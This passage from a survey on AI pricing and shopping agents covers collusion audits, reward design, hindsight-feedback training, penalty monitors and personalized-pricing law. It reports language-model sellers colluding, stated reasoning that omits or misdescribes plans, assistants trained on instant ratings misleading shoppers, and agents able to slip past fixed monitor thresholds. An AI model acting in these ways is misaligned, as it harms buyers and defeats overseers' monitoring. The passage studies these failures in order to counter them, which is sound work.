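Both faithfulness scores come from the markets with two sellers, where the top models' profit gains were larger but less reliable. Lee and Park used a competitive profit of 0.183 per seller, but the demand formula gives 0.223. One of their averages for Sonnet 4.5 also exceeds 100 percent, which should be impossible. If the profits are right, Sonnet's overall gain with two sellers falls from 98 to about 79 percent, GPT-5's from 56 to 30 percent, and Haiku's from 37 to 8 percent.

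Looking for inaccurate reasoning would not help an auditor find collusion. GPT-5 described the market most accurately and still earned more than the competitive profit. Structural faithfulness had no significant relationship with collusion in either type of market.

The four models that made supracompetitive profits with three sellers also had the smallest intent gaps, meaning that their stated attitudes best matched their prices. The Claude models said they wanted to cooperate, and then did. Reading their reasoning would have exposed them, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion" is too strong. The paper's conclusion that monitoring isn't enough on its own is better supported, because Mistral's three-seller profits were slightly above the competitive level even though its explanations contained no cooperative language.

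The intent measure is also crude. Two sellers that both keep their price at the monopoly level count as neutral, because neither prices above or below the other. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had only six to ten runs in the two-seller markets.

Even an honest explanation may leave out important information. Lee and Park cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used hints mentioned them less than 20 percent of the time. A model may also describe harmful conduct as good for the user, as the assistants trained on simulated approval did. A model's stated reasoning is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for clearing a seller. Lee and Park suggest combining it with audits of actual prices, or asking the model what it would do if a competitor behaved differently. However, a model that recognizes such a question as a test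 might change its answer.

### Choosing and combining audits

| Method | Access needed | What it can detect | False alarms | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices | Posted prices and wholesale costs | Margins that rise when rivals all adopt software | Other changes at the time of adoption | The cause of the increase, and personalized offers |
| Matched shoppers | Many accounts making the same request | Different prices or advice for different users | Chance differences between groups | High prices that everyone pays |
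| Regret audit | The seller's prices, probabilities and sales, and a range of costs | Profitable price changes the seller passed up | Poor pricing, too little experimentation, changing costs | Monopoly, personalized pricing, overstated costs |
| Reading the reasoning | The model's explanations, and its prices to check them against | Stated plans to keep prices high | Talk that doesn't affect prices | Plans the model leaves out or misdescribes |

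Only the matched shoppers directly test whether a seller treats users differently. The other three mainly detect weak competition, and none of the four measures how much consumer surplus buyers have lost.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how regulators looking for human cartels screen bids in electricity markets and public procurement for suspicious patterns, then give the flagged cases a closer, more expensive examination.

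The second step matters because collusion may be rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a test catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the competitive ones. It will flag 18 collusive markets and 49 competitive ones. Applying a second, equally accurate test to the flagged markets would leave about 16 collusive markets and 2 or 3 competitive ones, if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes may be related, though, because an auditor who underestimates an honest seller's costs will overestimate both the seller's margins and its regret.

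## Changing what the agent is rewarded for

An audit can show that an agent overcharges, but someone still has to change the agent. The most direct way is to change its reward, which could include consumer surplus as well as profit.

### Adding consumer surplus to the reward

Let L be the weight on consumer surplus, so that the agent maximizes

profit + L × consumer surplus

In the ten-buyer market, with one price for everyone and L = 0.6, the scores near the top are:

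| Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 28 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 21 | 21 | 33.6 |
| 5 | 24 | 15 | 33.0 |
| 6 | 25 | 10 | 31.0 |

The best price falls from 6 dollars to 4. The seller gets 21 dollars, which is 4 less than before, and the buyers together also get 21 dollars, which is 11 more. Any weight L between 0.5 and about 0.71 leads to the same price.

At L = 1, the agent's score depends only on the total gain from trade, so prices of 1 and 2 dollars score equally well. With L above 1, the agent in the ten-buyer market would sell below cost, because each dollar it gave away would add more than a dollar to its score. *Sales Policies for a Virtual Assistant* (2020) models an assistant that ranks and prices a seller's products. If the assistant maximizes either the total gain or consumer surplus, it sets every price at cost and the seller earns nothing.

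The weight stops working once the agent can charge each buyer separately. Raising the price by a dollar for someone who still buys adds 1 to profit and subtracts L from the weighted buyer surplus, for a net gain of 1 − L. If L is below 1, the agent therefore raises the price to the most the buyer will pay. Even at L = 0.99, it takes all 45 dollars. The weight worked with a single price because a price cut brought in new buyers, but an agent that prices individually already sells to them.

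The protection fades gradually as the agent learns more about its buyers:

| What the agent can tell | Prices at L = 0.6 | Seller earns | Buyers keep | Buyers keep at L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 21 | 21 | 10 |
| Who values the good at 5 or more | 2 and 5 | 27 | 18 | 11 |
| Also who values it at 8 or more | 2, 5 and 8 | 36 | 9 | 7 |
| Every buyer's value | Each buyer's value | 45 | 0 | 0 |

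Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the things a reward omits can fall to their lowest possible level. Here, consumer surplus falls to zero even though the reward includes it.

### Floors and caps

Under a hard floor, the agent maximizes profit but must keep consumer surplus at or above a set amount. If the floor is 20 dollars and the agent has data on every buyer's value, it sells to everyone who values the good above cost, keeps 25 dollars and leaves buyers 20. Putting a weight on consumer surplus in the reward can't reliably produce that split, because with a weight below 1 the agent takes all the surplus, and at exactly 1 every way of dividing it earns the agent the same reward.

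A floor on the total does not determine which buyers benefit, however. The agent could sell at cost to the two buyers with the highest values, who would keep 17 dollars between them, give a third buyer a 3-dollar discount, and charge everyone else their full value. A floor for each buyer would prevent this, but nobody could check it without knowing what each buyer would have paid.

A price cap is easier to check. Suppose the agent can charge each buyer their full value, up to a cap of 4 dollars. The seven buyers with values of 4 or more pay 4, and the buyers with values of 3 and 2 pay 3 and 2. Buyers keep 21 dollars, the same as at a single price of 4, and the seller earns 24, which is more than at that single price. The 499-dollar cap at ZipRecruiter worked much the same way. A cap has to cover the whole bill, or the agent can make up the difference with a fee at checkout. Whoever sets the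 cap also needs a rough idea of costs, because the seller will stop selling if the cap is below cost.

### Estimating what buyers keep

Both a weight and a floor require an estimate of consumer surplus, which sellers can't observe directly. *Multidimensional Dynamic Pricing for Welfare Maximization* (2016) studies a seller that wants to maximize buyers' value minus production cost but can't see how much buyers value anything. This seller has to experiment, as does one learning to personalize prices.

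Consumer surplus can be calculated from the same kind of data. In the ten-buyer market, it is the sum of the units that would sell at each whole-dollar price above the current one. At a price of 4 dollars, that is 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 dollars. A buyer who values a unit at 7 dollars is counted three times, at prices of 5, 6 and 7, which matches that buyer's surplus of 3 dollars.

Willingness to pay is hardest to estimate at the top of the range, among the people who gain most from a low price. A seller that has never charged more than 6 dollars has data for only the first two terms, or 11 of the 21 dollars, and must guess the rest.

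*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) assumes logit demand, so that consumer surplus can be calculated with a formula. The formula requires the quality of each product. Where quality is unknown, the paper proposes a substitute reward based only on prices and on which sellers the platform shows.

A more serious problem is that an agent can raise the estimate of consumer surplus without helping anyone. If months of recommendations make a user willing to pay more for a jacket, the user seems to gain more from buying it, so putting weight on consumer surplus would reward the agent for that persuasion. The estimate should therefore come from people the agent hasn't talked to, or from what users say after they have used the product for a while.

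### Ratings given after the outcome

An assistant trained on immediate ratings learns to make its advice sound good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected the ratings later. Their assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, helped simulated shoppers choose among three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full table of features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper then picked a product or left without one. Afterwards, a larger language model compared two such conversations on the shopper's behalf, and training reinforced the one it preferred.

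In the usual version, the comparison came right after the decision. In the hindsight version, the larger model first simulated what happened next, such as whether the new television had 8K resolution. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the shopper, so a false promise can't improve it. Because the outcomes are simulated, real customers don't have to make bad purchases to produce the data.

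The researchers scored each outcome by what the shopper got:

- Leaving without a product scored 0.
- Buying one that lacked the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable one scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A shopper who pays 600 dollars when a 500-dollar option would have been suitable therefore scores 0.83. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-2-7B's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 with immediate feedback, while its shoppers' average score fell to −0.71. An average that low means at least 71 percent of shoppers bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the score was 0.18. Hindsight feedback still worked when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, with a score of 0.12.

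Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, read the assistant's answers, made a choice and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
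| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first assistant would have been better off leaving without buying. But a company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to switch.

Feedback given in hindsight can miss harm to people who didn't buy, because they learned nothing further. The users that the booking assistant talked out of booking when its tool was down wouldn't have learned more either. A buyer who finds out that a television has the right resolution doesn't find out that a cheaper one had it too, so this feedback is better at exposing lies than at exposing high prices.

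Some consequences also arrive after the rating. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If each period's outcome is worth between a and b to the user, and outcomes one period later count γ times as much, then feedback after N periods misjudges the difference between two assistants by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (b − a) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 per month, each extra year of waiting cuts the largest possible error by 72 percent. This assumes that users recognise the harm once it happens, but the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs apparently didn't.

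The training also affected performance on tasks unrelated to shopping. On a test of spotting false answers to general questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57 percent before training, 50 percent after training on immediate shopping feedback and 58 percent after the hindsight version. On another benchmark, average accuracy on tasks that tend to elicit invented facts was 44 percent before training, 43 percent after the immediate version and 50 percent after the hindsight version. Neither version much changed a measure of how far answers shift toward the user's stated preference.

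### Limits on learning and information

When several pricing agents keep prices high together, better ratings do not help, but owners can restrict how an agent learns, how far ahead it looks or what information it receives.

Requiring low swap regret addresses both high prices that result from incomplete learning and high prices that an agent maintains only to avoid a price war. Hartline and colleagues argue that the requirement places little burden on a seller, because an algorithm with high swap regret is making mistakes visible in its own data. But the rule can be expensive for a patient seller that correctly expects retaliation.

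Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market charge 1.80 and earn 0.327 each. A seller that obeys the rule will cut its price to about 1.61 and earn 0.364 as long as its rival doesn't respond. If the rival does respond and prices fall to the competitive level, both earn 0.223. The first seller's profit ends up between 11 percent higher and 32 percent lower. Buyers also need every seller to follow the rule, because a seller that doesn't follow it can still exploit one that does.

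Giving an agent a short horizon, so that it values only current profit, or hiding rivals' prices from it weakens the threat of punishment. Put into the demand formula, the prices from Keppo and colleagues' example runs with DeepSeek give these results per period:

| Who is restricted | Restricted seller's profit | Other seller's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.327 | 0.424 |
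| One values only current profit | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.574 |
| One can't see its rival's prices | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.621 |
| Both value only current profit | 0.223 | – | 0.715 |

A seller that adopts a short horizon alone loses 9 percent of its profit, and its rival loses more. No seller would choose a short horizon freely, because a patient seller earns more against either kind of rival: 0.327 instead of 0.298 against a patient one, and 0.264 instead of 0.223 against a short-sighted one.

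A seller that is the only one to adopt price hiding loses 24 percent. In the example run, the seller that could see prices tried raising its own, but the other seller stayed at 1.60 regardless. The first seller then settled at 1.55 to take the other's customers. In both cases, buyers gained far more than the sellers lost.

If every seller accepts such limits, buyers can get most of the surplus they would get under competition. *How language model agents reshape price competition* reports that, in a market with 100 potential buyers, consumer surplus was 33.7 per period when agents had the full price history and 66.1 when they saw only summaries of their own results and committed to a range of prices for many rounds. The competitive level is 71.5.

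Neither limit fixes incomplete learning, which can keep prices high even among agents that ignore future profit or have no memory of rivals' prices. The effects also depend on the model. When Keppo and colleagues hid prices from one of two GPT-5-mini sellers, the average price fell from 2.31 to 2.09, still above the monopoly price. Two GPT-5-mini sellers with a short horizon charged 1.05, barely above cost and far below the competitive price.

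### Telling agents not to collude

With a language model, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Garra tested this on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the two prompts from the GPT-4 experiment. The added sentence began "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and warned that persistently high prices might bring penalties. This version imposed no penalties, so the only change was to what the agents read.

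A second version changed the profit figure that agents saw. Each seller built up a stock of damages, X, which grew with the amount it overcharged and lost a tenth of its value every period. The agent's reported profit became

profit − φX

where φ, the chance of detection, rose when prices had been high for 25 periods or had just jumped. If both sellers charged 1.80 for a long time, each would earn 32.7 per period and lose 8.8 of it, leaving little more than the competitive profit of 22.3. The agents never learned the formula, and their notes showed no clear sign that they suspected a regulator.

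| Treatment | Average price with the first prompt | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Lower reported profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

The change in reported profit had a larger effect than the warning. With the second prompt, prices were already below the competitive level, and both treatments raised the average slightly toward it. Garra also found that adding a third seller with random prices, which changes the market rather than the agent, lowered prices even further.

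The warning seems to have barely changed how much the agents wrote about price wars in each run. They wrote 503 sentences on the subject with the warning and 1,610 without it, but the first count appears to come from 14 runs and the second from 42, which works out to about 36 and 38 sentences per run.

Keppo and colleagues tested another instruction. They told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without saying how, and the price charged by two patient sellers dropped from 2.31 to 1.04 in five runs. Each seller would then earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so a company that tried this would probably soon remove the instruction. Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms have a reason to add such instructions, or that a regulator could verify them. The two warnings were worded differently and given to different models, so it is hard to say why one had so much more effect.

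### Training against collusion

Training might last longer than a sentence that anyone can delete. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The rational version learned to maximize its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to maximize

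½ × (own payoff, given what the other player is likely to do) + ½ × (own payoff if the other player did the same)

The second term asks what would happen if everyone acted this way. The paper then had copies of each model set prices in the two-seller market, which the training never mentioned, for three runs of 300 rounds with each prompt:

| Sellers | Price with the first prompt | Price with the second prompt |
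|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two rational | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Training on one game therefore only partly changed behaviour in another. With the first prompt, the moral sellers' collusion index was still 0.37, and their price differed by 0.20 depending on the prompt.

The moral version's lower prices are also puzzling. The other player in a pricing game is the rival seller, and if both sellers charged the same price, each would earn most at the monopoly price. The formula thus favours prices above the competitive level, and it doesn't include buyers. The paper interprets the low prices as consistent with the moral rule, but the rational training lowered prices too, so some of the drop may come from the fine-tuning itself. Three runs of an old model aren't enough to settle the question. Anyone who wants an agent to treat buyers well should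 probably include buyers in the training examples, because an agent taught to cooperate could just as easily learn to cooperate with other sellers.

Collusive strategies can carry over as well. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used automatic optimization to improve pricing agents' instructions. The resulting agents colluded more stably than agents that learned only from the history in their prompt, and their strategies also worked in markets they hadn't seen. A company that tunes its prompts for profit could end up with instructions that lead to collusion without asking for them. Its lawyers can read these instructions because they are written in plain language.

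## Rules for platforms, personal data and shared pricing software

A seller that restricts its own pricing agent usually earns less, so few will do it unless something else changes what is profitable. Marketplaces can change that by choosing which sellers shoppers see, and legislatures can by deciding which data and software sellers may use.

### Showing shoppers the sellers that cut prices

On a site like Amazon, many sellers may offer similar goods, but most shoppers buy from the one the site displays most prominently. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) proposes that marketplaces use this power to reward price cuts. Under its simpler rule, the marketplace displays only the cheapest seller and breaks ties at random.

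That makes undercutting more tempting, but a patient seller can still resist. Suppose two sellers charge the same high price and split a profit of π per period. A seller that undercuts gets nearly all of π once, and then both compete for the display until neither earns anything. The threat of that price war works if

(π/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 0.5

Without the rule, the threshold in Calvano and colleagues' market was 0.39. The simulated agents had a δ of 0.95, so the rule alone should not stop them from colluding.

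The second rule also depends on past prices. A seller that wins the display by cutting its price keeps an advantage in later periods as long as it keeps its price low. This makes undercutting profitable for longer and harder for the rival to punish.

Brero and colleagues tested both rules on Q-learning sellers in the same market, with five possible prices. Both rules raised consumer surplus, and the second raised it more. But under either rule, shoppers see only one product, and some would have preferred the other product.

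They then trained a platform agent to set its own rule, which hides any seller priced above a threshold. In each round of training, the platform committed to a rule, the sellers learned for 50,000 steps, and the platform received the consumer surplus from 30 further steps as its reward. In all ten runs, it learned a rule that kept both sellers visible at the lowest available price above cost, about 1.24. When the platform instead learned at the same time as the sellers and collected a reward at every step, it did no better than the second hand-written rule.

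A fixed threshold is effectively a price cap, and it fails in the same way. When the sellers' costs rose from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, consumer surplus under the fixed threshold fell to zero. A threshold that varied with the sellers' current prices performed much better, provided that the platform was trained with random prices in 40 percent of its scored steps.

### Why a platform paid by commission might refuse

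A platform that takes a percentage of sales doesn't share its shoppers' interest in low prices. With a 15 percent commission, and ignoring the commission's own effect on prices, the demand formula gives these results per period:

| Outcome | Price | Buyers keep | Sellers' profit before commission | Platform earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning agents, no rule | 1.775 | 0.445 | 0.644 | 0.221 |
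| Competitive price | 1.473 | 0.715 | 0.446 | 0.208 |
| Trained rule | 1.24 | 0.942 | 0.232 | 0.181 |
| One seller displayed at the same low price | 1.24 | 0.774 | 0.227 | 0.177 |

The trained rule more than doubles the surplus buyers keep, but it costs the platform 18 percent of its commission. The platform would need about 22 percent more shoppers to make up the loss. It might attract them if it competes with other marketplaces, but it has little reason to try if shoppers rarely leave. Commission peaks at a price of about 1.73, so a platform would earn more under a milder rule if prices were very high.

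Sellers lose too. Under the trained rule, they earn about half the competitive profit, and real sellers with fixed costs might leave.

Regulators may also object to how a platform chooses which offers to show. In June 2025, Germany's competition authority took the preliminary view that Amazon was abusing its power by hiding offers it considered too expensive. The authority worried that Amazon, which also sells goods itself, could control its competitors' prices. In 2022, the European Commission accepted Amazon's promise to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer. A rule that favours whoever cut prices the day before could comply with that promise if it applies to all sellers, but the platform would still be able to write rules that favour its own offers.

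### Fines for agents that divide a market

A monitor can instead leave the display alone and make collusion expensive. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in the market where Lin and colleagues' language models had stopped producing each other's goods. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs, and compared three sets of rules over 90 runs each:

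- In the first, the models simply maximized profit.
- In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market.
- In the third, a program watched the sellers' output and market shares. It first issued a warning, then fined a seller 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it from the market. Sellers that resumed competing could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

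The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score measures how much each seller specialized in one good and how much one seller dominated each good, compared with ordinary competition.

| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitor with penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban did not reliably lower scores. Grok's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Garra's warning about a regulator had lowered DeepSeek's prices, so the effect of words alone seems to depend on the model and the wording. The penalties reduced the score for all three models and all three mixed pairs.

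In the paper's theory, penalties deter collusion when

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. In Lin and colleagues' market, each seller would earn about 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 if it had one good to itself, a gain of 356. A 35 percent fine on 1,800 comes to 630, so it deters collusion only if its chance is at least 57 percent. With a 100 percent fine, a 20 percent chance is enough.

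The threat of fines alone often failed, and the monitor had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines. It checked for the same specialization and dominance that the researchers later used to score the runs. Two sellers could pass these checks by each making a little of both goods, which would keep prices high. Total profit fell by 16 percent, but fines account for some of that drop, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

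A marketplace could run such a monitor because it sees every sale. But it would lose commission if prices fell below the level that maximizes its revenue, so a regulator might have to require the monitoring.

### Laws on personal data

American states have started to restrict personalized pricing directly, often under the name "surveillance pricing". Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a law firm's guide, describes the state rules:

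| Law | Coverage | Main rule | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food at large grocery stores and on delivery services | No higher price for an individual based on personal data | October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services, plus other online sellers | A ban for the first group and a label for the others | July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries, including cleaning and beauty products | No prices based on personal data | August 1, 2027 |
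| New York, current law | Goods and services generally | A label | November 10, 2025 |
| New York, One Fair Price Act | Goods and services generally | No prices based on personal data | 180 days after it becomes law |

All the bans have exceptions, such as certain loyalty programs and discounts. New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by November 13, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) gives her deadline as December 31. Seattle's ban became law in October, and New York City's council approved one in November with fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

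The exceptions for discounts matter because a discount and a surcharge can produce the same prices. In the ten-buyer market, a seller could post a regular price of 10 dollars and offer each buyer who wouldn't pay that much a personal discount, down to the most that buyer would pay. Nobody would pay more than the regular price, but buyers would keep none of the surplus. Maryland's law forbids only higher prices and exempts some promotions, so a seller might legally do this. New Jersey's permits a discount only if the seller publishes the conditions and applies them uniformly, which leaves much less room for a price tailored to one person.

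The laws also differ in how much a violation costs. Maryland's attorney general must give a seller 45 days to correct a violation and can't penalize one that does. Consumers have no right to sue, so S in the deterrence formula is zero the first time a seller gets caught. New Jersey treats a violation as consumer fraud, for which courts can award triple damages. The New York bill sets penalties of up to $5,000 for a seller's first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one. The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) asks the governor to restore consumers' right to sue, which legislators removed before the vote.

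New York's current label, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", doesn't show whether shoppers are paying more or less than others. Connecticut's version, "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", gives them a better reason to look elsewhere, but that helps only if another seller offers a lower price.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also relies on disclosure, because Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright. *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) applies where consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. A seller would have to disclose that the price is personalized, the basis for personalizing it and the types of data used. The FTC argues that hiding this is likely to be unfair or deceptive because shoppers who don't know a price is personalized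 can't avoid it, for instance by browsing privately or shopping elsewhere.

The public had until September 25 to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Smalley reports that in October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. In the proposed statement, the FTC concedes that nobody knows how common personalized pricing is.

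Since May 2022, the European Union has required sellers to tell online shoppers when automated decision-making has personalized a price, but sellers need not say whether it raised the price. Britain, which had left the EU by then, has no equivalent rule. Both have stronger rules on some of the hidden charges that a pricing agent could discover by trial and error. In both places, shoppers can reclaim the cost of an extra that the seller added through a pre-ticked box, and British sellers must also include unavoidable fees in the advertised price.

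A ban on personal data would also end the lower prices that personalization gives some buyers. In the ZipRecruiter study, most employers would have paid less under personalized pricing than under the best single price. The ban also wouldn't stop a seller from charging random prices to learn about demand and then raising the price for everyone.

### One vendor for rival landlords

Personal-data laws don't address competitors buying their pricing software from the same company. If one vendor's software set both prices in the two-seller market, it could give each client its best response to the other, which leads to a price of 1.47. It could also maximize their combined profit by charging 1.92, and neither client would have to learn anything or contact the other. The vendor has a reason to choose the higher price, because clients that earn more are more likely to renew.

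A vendor can help rivals coordinate even if it only gives advice. Landlords often grant discounts privately, so a rival may not notice a price cut. Keppo and colleagues' formula implies that unnoticed cuts weaken the threat of a price war. Software that pools private lease data can reveal those cuts.

Calder-Wang and Kim studied American apartment rents from 2005 to 2019 in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They identified which property managers had adopted pricing software and compared their buildings with others in the same market. Some of the software's effect looked like better forecasting, since adopters raised rents more in booms and cut them more in downturns. But rents were also higher where more competitors used the software.

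To separate the two explanations, they estimated renters' demand and tested whether the rents were better explained by each landlord maximizing its own profit or by users of the same software maximizing their joint profit. The data favoured joint profit maximization. They estimated that coordination added about 25 dollars a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million homes, or roughly 1.3 billion dollars a year in total. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at about 70 dollars a month in 2024. Both figures depend on the estimated demand, because an error in it would change the estimate of the competitive rent.

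The US Justice Department sued RealPage, the largest vendor of rent-pricing software, in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed that its software would stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, though it could still train its models on such data that was at least a year old. RealPage also agreed to redesign features that discouraged price cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor, but it paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

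The settlement makes secret discounts harder to detect, which should weaken coordination. But one company still recommends rents to competing landlords, and its models can learn from old data how renters respond to prices. A monitor would have to check what the software maximizes as well as what data it receives.

States have gone further. Since January 2026, Connecticut has banned landlords from using software that processes competitors' private data to advise on rents or vacancies. New Jersey's rent-software law takes effect in July 2027. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that at least two businesses use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. Using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy is illegal, and so is coercing another business to adopt its recommendation. Greenberg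 Traurig notes that the law doesn't define coercion. The law also lets plaintiffs start a conspiracy case with less detail than before.

### Sellers whose agents learn separately

California's first prohibition requires an agreement, and the second requires coercion. Two sellers that train their own Q-learning agents can reach collusive prices without either. Two shops that independently give the same language model their competitors' prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, depending on how courts read the definition, but they wouldn't be breaking the law unless they also conspired or coerced someone.

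Federal law has the same gap. In August 2025, an American appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. Each hotel had its own contract with the vendor and could ignore the recommended prices, and the judges didn't think buying the same product restrained trade.

European law also covers looser forms of coordination, but it still requires some contact between sellers. In a 2016 case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3 percent cap on online discounts. The EU's highest court ruled that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they objected or otherwise distanced themselves. In the same year, Britain's competition authority fined a poster seller for agreeing with a rival not to undercut it on Amazon and using repricing software to carry out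 the agreement. Separately trained agents would leave no such message or agreement as evidence.

A legislature could ban certain pricing algorithms, rather than only agreements between companies. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that courts treat an algorithm as illegal if its design supports high prices through rewards and punishments. This rule would cover agents that never communicate, and companies could test their software before using it. But economists with complete access to simulated Q-learning agents still disagree about whether those agents punish price cuts, so it would be difficult to prove in court that an algorithm does. A ban on high swap regret avoids this question but requires far more sales data than most shops have.

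Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can already investigate a whole market and impose remedies if some feature of it harms competition, without finding that any company broke the law. Germany's authority has had a similar power since 2023. Either could, in principle, limit how often sellers change prices or restrict their software's access to competitors' prices. The process is slow, and sellers may have replaced their software by the time it ends. Hiding prices from competing sellers without hiding them from shoppers would also be difficult.

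### Agents that owe loyalty to their users

None of these rules stops an assistant from recommending the 1,200-dollar flight because the airline pays a commission. A human agent who secretly took that payment would usually break a duty of loyalty to the client. Richards and Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), propose that companies should owe a similar duty to people who trust them with personal data, which would bar companies from using the data or designing products against those people's interests. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues similarly argue that designers of AI systems should avoid conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest.

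In the flight example, the user loses 700 dollars and the assistant's owner earns 120. If users could recover their loss in court, steering would become unprofitable once about 17 percent of them did. With triple damages, 6 percent would be enough. But few readers in the e-book experiments noticed the persuasion, and users can't sue over steering they don't notice. A regulator would probably have to test assistants itself, with and without a sponsor.

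Khan and Pozen's broader objection, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), is that a company that earns its money from advertising has a continuing reason to work against its users, and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. They doubt that a vague duty to users can overcome this conflict, and they worry that it could distract from breaking up dominant companies or changing how those companies make money. A direct ban on commissions would be clearer than such a duty, but it would make free assistants harder to finance, and people who can't afford a subscription might get no advice.

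Financial advice offers some evidence on both approaches. Britain banned commissions on retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and an official review in 2016 found that many people with modest savings couldn't get affordable advice, though the ban wasn't the only cause. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared annuities, a retirement product, across American states with different legal duties for advisers. Customers' risk-adjusted returns were about a quarter of a percentage point a year higher where advisers had a duty to act in the client's interest.

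An assistant can also harm its user even if no seller pays it, as when ordinary chatbots led shoppers to spend more. A rule against conflicts of interest wouldn't cover that. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Advice that leads a few users to waste 40 dollars each on an extended warranty would probably fall below that threshold.

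A duty of loyalty to users doesn't restrain a pricing agent either, because it works for the seller. The duty is harder to apply when one company's models work for both sides, as Claude did in Project Deal. A human broker can usually represent a buyer and a seller in the same deal only if both know and agree. Under a similar rule, the company would have to tell its user who else it was working for before the agents start bargaining.
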